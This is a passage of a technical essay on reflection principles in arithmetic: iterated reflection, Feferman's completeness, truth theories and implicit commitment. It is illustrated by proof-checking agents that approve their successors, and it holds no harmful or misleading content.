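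The agent still can't believe that all its beliefs are true. Let δ be equivalent to ¬Bδ, and suppose the agent believes Bδ → δ. It believes that Bδ would imply both δ and ¬Bδ, so it believes ¬Bδ, and hence δ. This makes Bδ a theorem of the logic, so by necessitation the agent believes Bδ. It now believes both Bδ and ¬Bδ. The parent at the dam needs its successor's conclusions to be true, and it can't determine whether the gates are safe just from believing that those conclusions don't contradict each other.

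## Adding reflection as an axiom, one level at a time

The parent at the dam can keep ordinary arithmetic and ordinary provability if it is content to trust successors weaker than itself. Logicians build theories suited to this by adding the reflection principle for one theory to the axioms of the next. Let T₀ be PA. For each n, let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with uniform reflection for Tₙ, which is the axiom

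∀x (□_Tₙ⌜φ(x)⌝ → φ(x))

for every formula φ(x). If PA is sound, the axioms that T₁ adds are true, so T₁ is sound too, and the same reasoning works at every later level.

The formula □_Tₙ contains a description of the axioms of Tₙ, which don't include the new axioms. T₁ proves that PA is consistent, but it has no axiom about proofs that use its own new axioms, because those aren't proofs in PA. If we rewrote the description to cover the new axioms too, the theory would contain reflection for itself and be inconsistent.

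The union of all these theories is called T_ω. Any proof in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some Tₙ, and T_ω has reflection for each Tₙ. But T_ω doesn't have reflection for itself, because it would have to prove in a single statement that every Tₙ is sound, and it can only prove this for each n separately. Adding reflection for T_ω gives T_{ω+1}, and the process continues.

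Ordinals are labels for positions in sequences like this one. Two small examples use nothing but the ordinary numbers in an unusual order:

- 1, 2, 3, …, 0. Everything else comes before 0. This order has type ω + 1.
- 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …. All the even numbers come before all the odd ones. This order has type ω + ω, or ω·2.

In either order, if we start at any number and keep moving to an earlier one, we must eventually stop. From 1 in the second order we can jump to any even number, so the number of moves has no limit fixed in advance, but only finitely many remain after that jump. Orders in which every descent ends are called well-orders, and each ordinal is the type of some well-order. An ordinal is computable if a program can decide, for some order of that type, which of two numbers comes first. For any position a in such an order, T_a is PA plus uniform reflection for T_b, for every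 b before a.

### What one step adds

T₁ proves facts about numbers that have no obvious connection with proofs. The best-known example comes from Reuben Goodstein. It starts with a number such as 4, written in base 2, including the exponents, as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26. The next step is to write 26 in base 3, change every 3 to a 4, and subtract 1 again. The process continues in this way until the value is 0.

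| Base | Value | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The values grow, but the ordinals in the last column get smaller. (ω² is ω copies of ω in a row, and ω^ω comes after ω, ω², ω³ and so on.) Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so the sequence must reach 0. It reaches 0 when the base is 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 1, a number with about 121 million digits.

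For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence ends. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA doesn't prove the general statement that every Goodstein sequence ends. Larger starting numbers lead to taller towers of exponents, such as ω^(ω^ω), and the proofs for them need induction for more and more complex formulas. PA can check that there is a recipe for all these proofs, so it proves

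for every m, PA proves that the sequence starting from m ends.

Uniform reflection lets us delete the words "PA proves", so T₁ proves that every Goodstein sequence ends.

The ordinal ε₀ is the smallest ordinal larger than all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Transfinite induction up to an ordinal is the principle that if a property holds at a position whenever it holds at all earlier positions, then it holds at every position before that ordinal. PA proves this principle for each ordinal below ε₀. It can't prove it for ε₀ itself, because Gentzen used induction up to ε₀ to prove that PA is consistent.

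Kreisel and Lévy showed in 1968 that, over PA, uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to the schema of induction up to ε₀. One direction uses the Goodstein argument again. PA proves that, for every k, it proves induction up to the tower of height k, so reflection gives induction up to every tower, and therefore up to ε₀. For the other direction, Gentzen's method turns any proof in PA into an infinite tree of height below ε₀, in which no line is much more complex than the conclusion. One of the partial truth predicates therefore covers all the lines, and induction on the height shows that they are all true.

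### Every truth, and no way to find it

Turing showed in 1939 that for any true Π1 sentence, there is a way to continue the sequence of theories so that level ω + 1 proves it. He conjectured that longer sequences of local reflection would prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman showed in 1962 that this is false for local reflection but true for uniform reflection.

These results depend on an easily missed choice of formula. To write down the axioms of level ω + 1, we need a formula that picks out the axioms of T_ω, and Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that there are many. We can pick one that already contains the answer to our question. Suppose the dam runs by fixed, computable laws, and let φ be "the water stays low on every future day".

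1. Write a program that lists the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. In between, it calculates the water level for day 1, day 2 and so on. If the level is ever too high, it adds 0 = 1 to the list.
2. If φ is true, this program lists exactly the axioms of T_ω.
3. Level ω + 1 adds reflection for whatever the program lists. It therefore proves that the list is consistent, and so that 0 = 1 is never on it.
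4. From the program's code, level ω + 1 can prove that 0 = 1 would be on the list if φ were false. So it proves φ.

Turing put the check into the description of the ordinal, but the principle is the same. To know that the program lists exactly the axioms of T_ω, we must already know that the water stays low. If the water doesn't stay low, the new level is inconsistent and so still proves that it does. Turing saw this and wrote that his theorem "as usual is of no value".

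Feferman's original proof was very difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a much shorter one:

1. From any arithmetical sentence φ, construct a computable order that has an endless descent exactly when φ is false.
2. PA plus transfinite induction along this order proves φ.
3. Adding uniform reflection once for each position in the order, and then once more, proves transfinite induction along it.

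The third step uses Löb's theorem. Let θ be the claim that, in every order of this kind, the theory at position a proves induction up to any earlier position b. Suppose θ is provable. Then PA proves that for every c before b, the theory at b proves induction up to c. The theory at a has reflection for the theory at b, so it proves induction up to c for every c before b, and therefore induction up to b. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if θ is provable, then θ holds. By Löb's theorem, PA proves θ.

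This proof has the same limitation as Turing's. Adding reflection along the order is safe if the order has no endless descent, but the absence of endless descent is equivalent to φ, the sentence we wanted to prove.

Pakhomov and colleagues also work out how long the sequences need to be. An order of type ωⁿ + 1 is enough to prove any true sentence with at most 2n + 1 alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", starting with "for every", and they show that these lengths can't be improved in general. For Π1 sentences, n is 0 and the order has two positions. (Turing needed ω + 1 because he used a stricter system of notation, in which the description of a finite ordinal can't carry extra information.) Since two positions are enough to prove any true Π1 sentence, the length of a sequence doesn't measure how hard a sentence is to prove, and the information comes from how the order is described.

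An agent can't get around this by settling on one good description. A single computable order gives a theory whose axioms a computer can list, and by Gödel's theorem such a theory, if consistent, cannot prove some true Π1 sentences. Feferman found infinite paths through the ordinal notations along which uniform reflection proves every truth of arithmetic, but Walsh notes that picking out such a path is harder than picking out the truths themselves.

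The agent could instead refuse to use a level until an earlier level has proved that the order leading to it is a well-order. Logicians call this an autonomous progression. It rules out the trick with the water level, but it also limits how far the agent can go. Halbach reports that adding uniform reflection to PA in this way gives the same arithmetical theorems as PA with a finite tower of truth predicates.

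One can also fix a standard notation for ordinals in advance. Lev Beklemishev does this to measure the strength of theories, starting from a weak arithmetic and adding consistency statements level by level. On this measure, PA has strength ε₀ and PA plus Con(PA) has strength ε₀·2. This comes close to Turing's hope of classifying theorems by their depth. The method works well for the theories that logicians usually study, but nobody has defined a "natural" notation, so we don't know how to state in general which notations are safe.

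### Seven rewrites, or very many

Fallenstein and Soares use the levels to repair their proof-checking agent, with ZFC instead of PA as T₀. An agent that verifies proofs in T₇ can approve a successor that verifies proofs in T₆, because T₇ contains the reflection principle that the argument was missing. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is left with ZFC and the argument no longer works, which Fallenstein and Soares don't find particularly satisfactory.

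Starting at level ω, rather than at a finite level such as seven million, means the agent's number of rewrites isn't limited in advance. The agent sets the limit when it builds its first successor, by giving that successor a finite level. An agent at ω·2 can put off this choice once more, but not forever, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Such a chain could still be very long. An agent that starts at level ω^ω could give its successors the levels in the last column of the Goodstein table, one row for each rewrite. The chain would run out of levels after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 rewrites, far more than any machine could carry out. So its finite length isn't a serious practical limit if the designers accept all the levels up to ω^ω at the start.

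The more serious problem is that each agent has to trust less than its parent did. An agent at T₇ still can't approve an exact copy of itself, or rely on theorems of T₇ from the machine next to the dam without checking the proofs. Successors also can't prove everything their parents could. If T₀ is PA and the safety of some action depends on every Goodstein sequence ending, an agent at T₁ can prove the action is safe, but its successor at T₀ can't. For some kinds of goals, this descent can be avoided by using a sequence of theories in which an agent at each level trusts the theory one level up.

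### Does accepting a theory commit you to its soundness?

Designers who want their agent to start at T₇ need a reason to believe seven layers of axioms that ZFC doesn't prove. The implicit commitment thesis is supposed to give them one. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. You accept a theory S, so you are prepared to believe whatever you prove in it.
2. If you thought that S might prove something false, you would have a reason not to rely on its proofs.
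3. So, for each φ, you are committed to "if S proves φ, then φ".
4. By Löb's theorem, S doesn't prove this unless it proves φ, so your commitments go beyond S.
5. If you accept these new axioms, you have a new theory, and the argument applies to it as well.

The last step can lead to a contradiction. Solovay's theory, PA plus "PA is not consistent", is consistent, but it contradicts its own reflection principle. According to the thesis, anyone who accepts this theory is therefore committed to every sentence. Halbach calls this the overthinking objection. If the thesis is right, then before accepting a theory we have to check that it remains consistent at every level reflection would add.

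Walter Dean has a different objection, to step 3. Brauer (2022) sets out Dean's reasoning in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* before replying to it. Some views about the foundations of mathematics justify a particular theory and nothing stronger. Dean calls such a theory epistemically stable. If accepting the theory committed people who hold such a view to its reflection principle, their view would have to justify that principle too. But the theory doesn't prove the principle, so the view would justify something stronger than the theory.

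Dean's first example is finitism, as William Tait describes it. The finitist thinks of numbers as finite sequences and accepts only functions that she can construct step by step from functions she already has. Tait argues that this gives exactly primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. Dean's second example is Daniel Isaacson's thesis. *A defense of Isaacson's thesis* (Dopico, 2024) describes it as the claim that PA proves all and only the truths we can grasp just from understanding the structure of the natural numbers. *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2019) adds Edward Nelson's ultrafinitism, which is associated with theories even weaker than primitive recursive arithmetic.

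Kreisel and Lévy's result strengthens the objection. If accepting PA commits people to uniform reflection, it also commits them to induction up to ε₀, and many people who accept ordinary induction have never heard of ε₀. Brauer doesn't find this commitment implausible, and he thinks the disagreement rests on intuitions that neither side can settle.

### Horsten's answer

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, agrees with Dean that there is nothing irrational about accepting PA and stopping there. He defends a weaker claim, that people who know PA can come to know that it is consistent without having to justify it. This happens in three stages:

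- They notice that they are disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
- They realise that a contradiction in PA would undermine their whole project, so they have been relying on its consistency all along. They can now either accept PA less firmly than before or come to believe that it is consistent.
- They translate this belief into arithmetic, as Con(PA).

The second stage uses an idea of Crispin Wright's. Every inquiry has presuppositions, and Wright thinks we may rely on one without justifying it if we have no good reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. Horsten goes further and holds that we may also believe it, but he requires that the original theory be justified. Someone who believes everything a guru says, for no good reason, can't become entitled to think the guru reliable just by noticing that he relies on the guru.

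Halbach says he wouldn't accept this reasoning in a logic exam as a substitute for a soundness proof. Such proofs aren't trivial, and logicians have made bad mistakes even in stating their rules. He also thinks Horsten's claim is too broad, because of Solovay's theory. This second criticism seems weaker, since Horsten is discussing people who know the axioms of their theory, and nobody can know a false axiom. But a person can't always tell whether she knows something or only believes it, and Halbach wants conditions that she can check herself.

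Horsten claims only consistency, not uniform reflection. Consistency is enough for the parent at the dam when the goal is a Π1 sentence. But Horsten allows that people may reasonably be less sure of ZFC than of PA, and not believe that ZFC is consistent. In that case, his argument gives the designers no reason to add even the first level above ZFC.

### Brauer's answer

Brauer argues for something stronger, but only about theories of which we are mathematically certain, meaning that we have no mathematical reason to doubt them. His argument has two premises:

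1. It is certain that if φ is provable from the axioms, then if the axioms hold, so does φ.
2. If a conditional is certain and its first half is certain, then its second half is certain.

We can rearrange the first premise as "if the axioms hold, then if φ is provable from them, φ holds". If the axioms are certain, the second premise makes local reflection certain too. Brauer says this doesn't require a theory of truth, because talk of sentences "holding" is only a vivid way of putting the point.

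This argument works well for a theory with finitely many axioms, such as Robinson arithmetic, which is Brauer's own example. For such a theory, "the axioms hold" is a single sentence of arithmetic, and PA can prove what the first premise claims to be certain. PA has infinitely many axioms, and no sentence of arithmetic states that they all hold. Being certain of each axiom separately isn't enough, because the second premise then gives us only what follows from finitely many axioms, and reflection for PA isn't among those consequences. We also have to be certain of the axioms taken together. Brauer requires that we accept the theory under a fixed description and recognise the induction schema as fully general, which may give us this further certainty. But then much of the argument depends on what it means to accept a schema.

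Brauer's reply about finitism relies on the same requirement. The finitist can accept each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic, but since she has no general notion of a function, she has no description under which she could accept the whole theory. The thesis therefore doesn't apply to her. Brauer concedes more in his reply about Isaacson. He admits that a very clever animal might understand numbers well enough to accept PA and still have no general concept of proof, in which case it wouldn't be committed to reflection. He restricts the thesis to creatures that have this concept, as people generally do.

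An agent that studies its successor's proofs has a concept of proof, so it would meet that condition. But Brauer defends only local reflection and takes no position on uniform reflection, which the parent needs unless its successor has only a few possible actions. *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022) derives uniform reflection from general principles about what commitments include. Brauer also suggests that some axioms of ZFC may not be mathematically certain, so his argument may not support the levels that Fallenstein and Soares use.

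If he is right about PA, certainty passes from each level to the next. He concludes that nobody can be mathematically certain that some list of axioms contains exactly what is mathematically certain. Anyone who was certain of this would also be certain that the list is consistent, which the list doesn't prove. The designers of an agent have to stop somewhere and write down its axioms. Wherever they stop, their reason for adding the last level is an equally good reason to add another, and the agent needs that further level to trust a copy of itself.

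## Deriving reflection from a theory of truth or of commitment

Designers who add levels of reflection to an agent's theory have to accept each new axiom without a proof. But most people, if asked why everything PA proves is true, would argue that its axioms are true and the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths. PA can carry out this argument for any finite list of its axioms, using a partial truth predicate that covers them. To carry it out for all of PA at once, we have to add a truth predicate that works for every sentence of arithmetic.

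### The soundness proof

The new symbol True applies to codes of arithmetical sentences. It comes with four axioms, or clauses:

- An equation is true exactly when its two sides have the same value.
- ¬φ is true exactly when φ isn't.
- φ ∧ ψ is true exactly when φ and ψ both are.
- "For every x, φ(x)" is true exactly when φ(n) is true for every number n.

Logicians call PA with these clauses CT⁻ (the letters stand for "compositional truth"). The theory CT has, in addition, an induction axiom for every formula that contains True. CT proves global reflection for PA:

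1. Every axiom of PA is true. The clauses settle the few axioms about zero, addition and multiplication. The induction axiom for φ is true if the following holds: when φ(0) is true, and φ(n + 1) is true whenever φ(n) is, then φ(n) is true for every n. This is induction for the property "φ(n) is true". Since φ is a variable here, a single induction axiom about True covers all of PA's infinitely many.
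2. The rules preserve truth. For example, if φ → ψ and φ are true, the clauses imply that ψ is.
3. Take any proof in PA. If all its lines up to some point are true, so is the next one. By induction, every line is true.
4. The last line is therefore true.

For each formula φ(x), CT proves True(φ(x)) ↔ φ(x) by applying its truth clauses finitely many times, so it also proves uniform reflection for PA. A parent agent at the dam that reasons in CT can therefore approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA.

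Halbach points out that this works for any theory whose axioms come from finitely many schemata, as those of PA and ZFC do. With other infinite lists of axioms, we may be able to prove that each axiom is true but not that all of them are. His example uses truth predicates indexed downward without end. Adding the truth axioms can also make a consistent theory inconsistent. This happens to Solovay's theory, PA plus "PA is not consistent", if we add the truth axioms and full induction, because it can then prove that PA has only true theorems and is therefore consistent.

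### How much induction the proof needs

Steps 1 and 3 use induction for formulas that contain True. Without it, the clauses prove no new arithmetic, because they constrain the truth of very long sentences too weakly. In some nonstandard models, a predicate can satisfy every clause and still count as true the sentence "0 = 1 or 0 = 1 or 0 = 1…", with a nonstandard number of copies. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, the clauses imply that the sentence with one copy fewer is also true. Repeating this step never produces a contradiction, because removing a standard number of copies never leaves just 0 = 1. Induction would rule out such a predicate by proving that the sentence isn't true for any number of copies, including nonstandard ones.

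Logicians have looked for the weakest addition to CT⁻ that restores reflection. One candidate is bounded induction for True, which covers only formulas whose quantifiers all have a limit, as in "for every y below x". CT⁻ with this addition is called CT₀. It isn't obviously strong enough for the soundness proof, which has to show, line by line, that each line of a proof is true for all values of its variables. That claim quantifies over all numbers, with no limit, so bounded induction doesn't directly cover it.

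Henryk Kotlarski published a proof that CT₀ implies global reflection, but Albert Visser and Richard Heck independently found a gap in it. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) recounts that it was then unclear whether the theorem was true. That paper showed that a version of CT₀ proves new arithmetical theorems, and that adding global reflection to this version would not let it prove more. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) reports that a doctoral thesis by one of its authors has since settled the question by showing that CT₀ is the same theory as CT⁻ plus global reflection.

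| Added to CT⁻ | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No new arithmetic |
| Bounded induction for True | CT₀ |
| Global reflection for PA | CT₀ |
| "Whatever follows from true sentences by propositional logic is true" | CT₀ |
| Full induction for True restricted to sentences up to any given size | CT₀ |
| Full induction for True | CT, which is stronger |

The fourth row is the most surprising, because propositional logic deals only with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", and does not involve the axioms of PA. But we can use it to derive the negation of the long string of 0 = 1's from 0 ≠ 1.

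### Whether this counts as a derivation

Given the clauses, bounded induction for True and global reflection for PA are equivalent. The clauses alone prove no new theorems about numbers. The soundness proof therefore depends on bounded induction for its new arithmetic, and this assumption is at least as strong as the proof's conclusion. In that sense, CT₀ assumes reflection in a different form.

There may still be better reasons for one assumption than for the other. Many people think induction holds for any definite property of numbers, and that PA restricts it to arithmetical formulas only because PA has no others. If they also think truth is a definite property, they can accept induction for True without considering proofs. But this won't help someone who doubts that PA is consistent. Such doubts are usually about induction for complicated formulas, and the soundness proof applies induction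 to a property more complicated than any PA can express.

Brauer sees two problems with using this proof to defend implicit commitment. The proof fails on some popular theories of truth. Where it succeeds, the commitment to reflection is no longer implicit, because reflection is a theorem of PA plus the truth theory, and we then have to ask what justifies the truth theory. Halbach says he doesn't know how to obtain reflection principles without extra resources. On his view, results like these show what a particular resource lets us derive, and they don't uncover anything already implicit in accepting PA.

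Nicolai and Piazza propose a compromise in which anyone who accepts a theory is committed to its "semantic core", which includes the claim that its axioms are true, but whether they are also committed to reflection depends on their reasons for accepting the theory. This is coherent because the core can be very weak. One formalisation includes True(φ(x)) ↔ φ(x) for each arithmetical formula φ(x) and, for each formula φ(x), the statement that all axioms of that form are true. It has no induction for True. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* shows that if the theory's axioms come from a schema, adding this core gives no new theorems in the theory's original language. Any single proof mentions only finitely many formulas, so we can replace True throughout with an arithmetical formula that handles just those.

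### What the agent gains

CT's truth predicate, True, applies only to sentences of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of CT can serve as a truth predicate for all of CT's sentences, so CT can't express its own global reflection principle. To approve a successor that reasons in CT, the parent needs a second predicate, True₂, with clauses for sentences that contain True. The parent then reasons in a new theory, and it would need a third predicate to state that theory's truth. Each parent in the chain has one more truth predicate than its successor.

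But a single truth predicate yields many levels of plain reflection. Once CT₀ has proved that the theorems of PA are true, it can prove that the axioms of T₁, the first level above PA, are also true, because the new axioms state only that sentences provable in PA hold. It follows that the theorems of T₁ are true, then the axioms of T₂, and so on. According to *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth*, CT₀ proves the same arithmetical sentences as T_ω, the union of all the finite levels. A parent that reasons in CT₀ could therefore start its successor at any finite level. With full induction, CT can also prove that every theorem of every Tₙ is true, and hence that T_ω is sound.

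The gap widens in autonomous progressions, where each extension is allowed only if an earlier theory proves that the order leading to it is a well-order. Under this condition, repeatedly adding uniform reflection to PA yields only the arithmetical theorems of a finite tower of truth predicates. Halbach reports that adding truth predicates under the same condition gives towers of any height below Γ₀, an ordinal far larger than ε₀. An agent anywhere in such a tower still can't approve an exact copy of itself.

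### Truth that applies to its own language

An agent with a truth predicate for its own language wouldn't need a new predicate at each level. But by Montague's argument, such a predicate can't satisfy both "if φ is true, then φ" for every φ and the rule of necessitation, which lets us infer that φ is true once we have proved φ. Most theories of self-applicable truth give up one or the other.

The Kripke–Feferman theory gives up necessitation. If we add an axiom that a sentence and its negation are never both true, the theory proves the liar sentence, which is equivalent to its own untruth. The theory therefore proves that one of its own theorems isn't true, and adding "everything this theory proves is true" makes it inconsistent. William Reinhardt suggested using the theory only as an instrument for finding out which sentences are true, without believing all its theorems. *Implicit commitments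 of instrumental acceptance* compares the commitments of someone who accepts the theory in this way with those of someone who accepts it outright.

Halbach examines a theory of the other kind, which he calls RL(0). It consists of PA with full induction and the clauses for "not", "and" and "every", which now cover all sentences, including those that contain True. It has no clause for equations. RL(0) proves that every logical truth is true (leaving aside the logic of identity), including those that contain True. If every atomic sentence is counted as false and the clauses determine the rest, all the instances of a formula get the same value, so "for every" makes no difference and a program can calculate the value of any sentence. PA can define this calculation, and the resulting values satisfy all the axioms about True, so RL(0) proves no arithmetic that PA doesn't already prove.

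Halbach thinks RL(0) looks reasonable and reflects on it repeatedly. For each n, RL(n + 1) is RL(n) plus the axiom that everything RL(n) proves is true, including theorems that contain True. The first step supplies the missing clause for equations. If an equation holds, PA proves it, so it is true. If it doesn't hold, PA proves its negation, so the negation is true and the equation isn't. RL(1) therefore proves True(φ(x)) ↔ φ(x) for every arithmetical formula, and RL(n + 1) proves uniform reflection for RL(n), restricted to arithmetical formulas. An agent that uses RL(7) can approve a successor that uses RL(6), and both use the same truth predicate. No level proves a false arithmetical sentence.

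Their union, RL(ω), still has a serious defect, which follows from an argument Vann McGee published in 1985. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence M equivalent to "for some n, Mₙ is not true", where M₀ is M, M₁ is the sentence "M₀ is true", M₂ is "M₁ is true", and so on.

1. Suppose M is false. Then every Mₙ is true, and so M₀, which is M, is true.
2. M₁, M₂ and the rest are also true, so "Mₙ is true" is a true sentence for every n. By the clause for "every", the sentence "for every n, Mₙ is true" is true as well. This is equivalent to ¬M, so ¬M is true and M isn't. That contradicts step 1.
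3. So M is a theorem, and RL(1) already proves it. RL(2) then proves that M₀ is true, RL(3) proves that M₁ is true, and each further level proves the next case.

RL(ω) proves that some Mₙ isn't true and also proves, for each particular n, that Mₙ is true. It is still consistent because no single proof covers all these cases. Adding uniform reflection for RL(ω) produces a contradiction, because the resulting theory proves that every Mₙ is true.

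This gives Halbach a better case for the overthinking objection than Solovay's theory, which proves a falsehood about numbers from the start. Here every finite level is correct about numbers, but reflecting once more on all of them is fatal. A defender of implicit commitment could reply that RL(0) wasn't reasonable, but Halbach asks what would then make a theory unreasonable. The case should also worry designers, because adding reflection to an agent's theory can be a mistake even if the theory passes every check on its arithmetical theorems.

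### Believability

Cezary Cieśliński starts from what it is reasonable to accept and doesn't rely on a soundness proof. He introduces a predicate B for "believable". A sentence is believable if there is a reason to accept it that is normally good enough, provided we have no reason to reject it. A proof in a theory we accept is such a reason. But if someone found a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, we would give up PA rather than accept that 0 = 1.

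Let K be the theory we accept, which includes PA. Cieśliński's system contains K, with induction for formulas that contain B, and adds two axioms and two rules:

- Everything that K proves is believable.
- If φ → ψ and φ are believable, so is ψ.
- From a proof of φ, infer that φ is believable.
- From a proof of "for every x, φ(x) is believable", infer that "for every x, φ(x)" is believable.

The last rule, called GEN, does most of the work in deriving uniform reflection:

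1. For any numbers x and y, K proves "if y codes a proof of φ(x) in K, then φ(x)", by the two-case argument for a single proof. PA proves that K proves all these sentences.
2. By the first axiom, they are all believable.
3. By GEN, it is believable that for every x and y, if y codes a proof of φ(x) in K, then φ(x).

That is uniform reflection for φ. We can now repeat the steps with uniform reflection added to K. GEN also helps people who hold that sentences like "'0 = 0' is true exactly when 0 = 0" fully describe truth. An infinite collection of such sentences proves each instance of the general clause for "not" without proving the clause itself, so GEN makes the clause believable.

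Cieśliński defends the rule GEN with an example. Someone trusts the Pope on matters of faith and learns that he has declared every book by a certain theologian heretical. They then have good reason to think all the books are heretical, even without knowing what the Pope found wrong with each. Cieśliński makes GEN a rule instead of an axiom because we might have a separate reason to accept each case without having one that covers them all. The rule applies only once we have proved that every case is believable, and that proof is a single reason to accept them all.

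A critic would reject GEN by pointing to a lottery, where a single argument shows that each ticket will probably lose but gives no reason to think that all of them will. Cieśliński can answer that we also know that some ticket will win, so the situation isn't normal and we shouldn't accept the conclusion. But this doesn't tell us whether proofs in K are more like the Pope's verdicts or lottery tickets. Proofs differ from tickets because none leads to a falsehood if the axioms are all true, but anyone who relies on this difference is assuming that K is sound.

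GEN can also go wrong when K is consistent. If K is RL(ω), for example, PA can prove that K proves both "some Mₙ isn't true" and each case of "Mₙ is true", so GEN makes a contradiction believable. Cieśliński finds the same problem with a closely related theory of truth, and he blames the theory, not the rule. He also proves that if the ordinary numbers satisfy K, under a suitable interpretation of any extra symbols, they satisfy everything that the system proves believable. The theorem requires that K doesn't mention believability, so it doesn't cover an agent that applies the system to a successor reasoning with the same predicate.

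The agent also needs a rule for acting, because the system proves only that reflection is believable, and the parent at the dam needs reflection itself. Cieśliński suggests that we accept a sentence once we have proved it believable, unless we know of a proof that its negation is believable, either in this system or in one built on another well-established theory. An agent following this advice will accept uniform reflection for PA. But it then accepts more than PA proves, and by Löb's theorem it can't derive reflection for everything it accepts.

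Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, compare this approach with its main competitors and argue that the formal results favour it. But they don't think it achieves everything Cieśliński wanted, and argue in particular that it doesn't support the view that truth is an epistemically "light" notion.

### Commitment without truth or belief

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai ask what the commitments of a theory must include, without trying to define commitment fully. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* reviews their two principles for theories of arithmetic:

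- Invariance. Suppose a fast program turns every proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in T′, and a weak theory of arithmetic proves that it does. Then every commitment of T is a commitment of T′.
- Generalisation (their own name for it is "reflection"). If the weak theory proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every number n, then "for every x, φ(x)" is a commitment of T.

Each principle is harmless alone. If the commitments of T are simply its theorems, they satisfy invariance. For theories whose axioms come from a schema, the weak semantic core described earlier satisfies generalisation without proving any new arithmetic. Together, though, the principles yield uniform reflection:

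1. Choose a formula φ(x). Let T′ be T plus, for all numbers x and y, the axiom "if y codes a proof of φ(x) in T, then φ(x)".
2. By generalisation, T′ is committed to the claim that for every x and y, if y codes a proof of φ(x) in T, then φ(x).
3. T already proves each of the new axioms by the same two-case argument as before, and a fast program can write out the proofs. By invariance, the commitments of T′ are also commitments of T.
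4. So T is committed to uniform reflection for φ.

Both principles hold if we take the commitments of T to be whatever follows from T plus uniform reflection for T, so they don't imply any further commitments.

We can also ask about the commitments of the resulting theory, and repeat this for each new theory. Łełyk and Nicolai prove that this process yields at least every level of uniform reflection below ω², and they conjecture that it reaches ω^ω.

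Applying the principles to ZFC, the theory used by Fallenstein and Soares's agent, takes more care because generalisation needs a name for each object, and the usual language of set theory has no names. If we add names for the finite ordinals, which serve as numbers in set theory, the derivation gives uniform reflection for statements about numbers. That would be enough for a parent whose successor has a numbered list of possible actions. But adding a name for every set gives nothing new. The axioms of ZFC don't mention these names, so if φ(c) is provable for a new name c, the same proof works for any other set, and ZFC already proves "for every x, φ(x)". Łełyk and Nicolai prefer to compare theories through translations between their languages, which brings back a suitable form of uniform reflection.

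Invariance is the premise a critic is most likely to reject. Brauer holds that people accept a theory under a particular description of its axioms, and may have good reason to accept it under one description but not another. The description changes in step 1, where infinitely many theorems of T become axioms of T′. Generalisation is plausible for axioms because someone who accepts a list of axioms presumably accepts every axiom on it. But someone who accepts T has a separate proof for each of the new sentences, and hasn't accepted them as a list. Together, the principles let us infer "for every x, φ(x)" from "T proves φ(n) for every n", as long as the weak theory can verify the proofs. GEN allows the same inference inside the scope of "believable". Weaver had shown that no consistent theory containing PA can make this inference in general about its own proofs.

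Invariance and generalisation also apply to theories that nobody should accept, such as Solovay's, so the overthinking objection arises here too. Łełyk and Nicolai could reply that someone who accepts a false theory should expect to be committed to a contradiction. But an agent's designers would then have to know that its theory is sound before they could safely act on the commitments that come with it.

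## Endless sequences of theories that each trust the next

A chain of agents that descends through levels of reflection must end, because ordinals can't decrease forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, meaning that Tₙ proves uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that reasons in T₀ could then build a successor that reasons in T₁, which could build one that reasons in T₂, and so on. No theory in the sequence has to trust itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't immediately rule the sequence out.

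### The simple version

The obvious definition is that Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

∀x (□_Tₙ₊₁⌜φ(x)⌝ → φ(x)).

This definition makes sense even though describing the axioms of T₀ requires a description of T₁, which requires a description of T₂, with no last theory to start from. Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein worked out why, and Stiennon wrote up their argument in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*. The diagonal lemma gives a single formula Ax(n, x), meaning "x is an axiom of Tₙ", that covers all the theories at once. PA proves that Ax(n, x) holds exactly when x is either an axiom of PA or a reflection axiom for the theory whose axioms are the sentences y satisfying Ax(n + 1, y). The formula can refer to its own code, so we don't have to write down the later theories first.

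Different formulas might satisfy this condition, but they always give theories with the same theorems. Suppose U₀, U₁, … and V₀, V₁, … are two sequences that fit the definition.

1. Assume PA proves that Uₙ and Vₙ have the same theorems for every n.
2. Each Uₙ contains PA, so it proves this too.
3. The extra axioms of Uₙ are about provability in Uₙ₊₁. By step 2, Uₙ can replace "provable in Uₙ₊₁" with "provable in Vₙ₊₁", which turns them into the extra axioms of Vₙ. So Uₙ proves everything that Vₙ does, and the same argument works in reverse.
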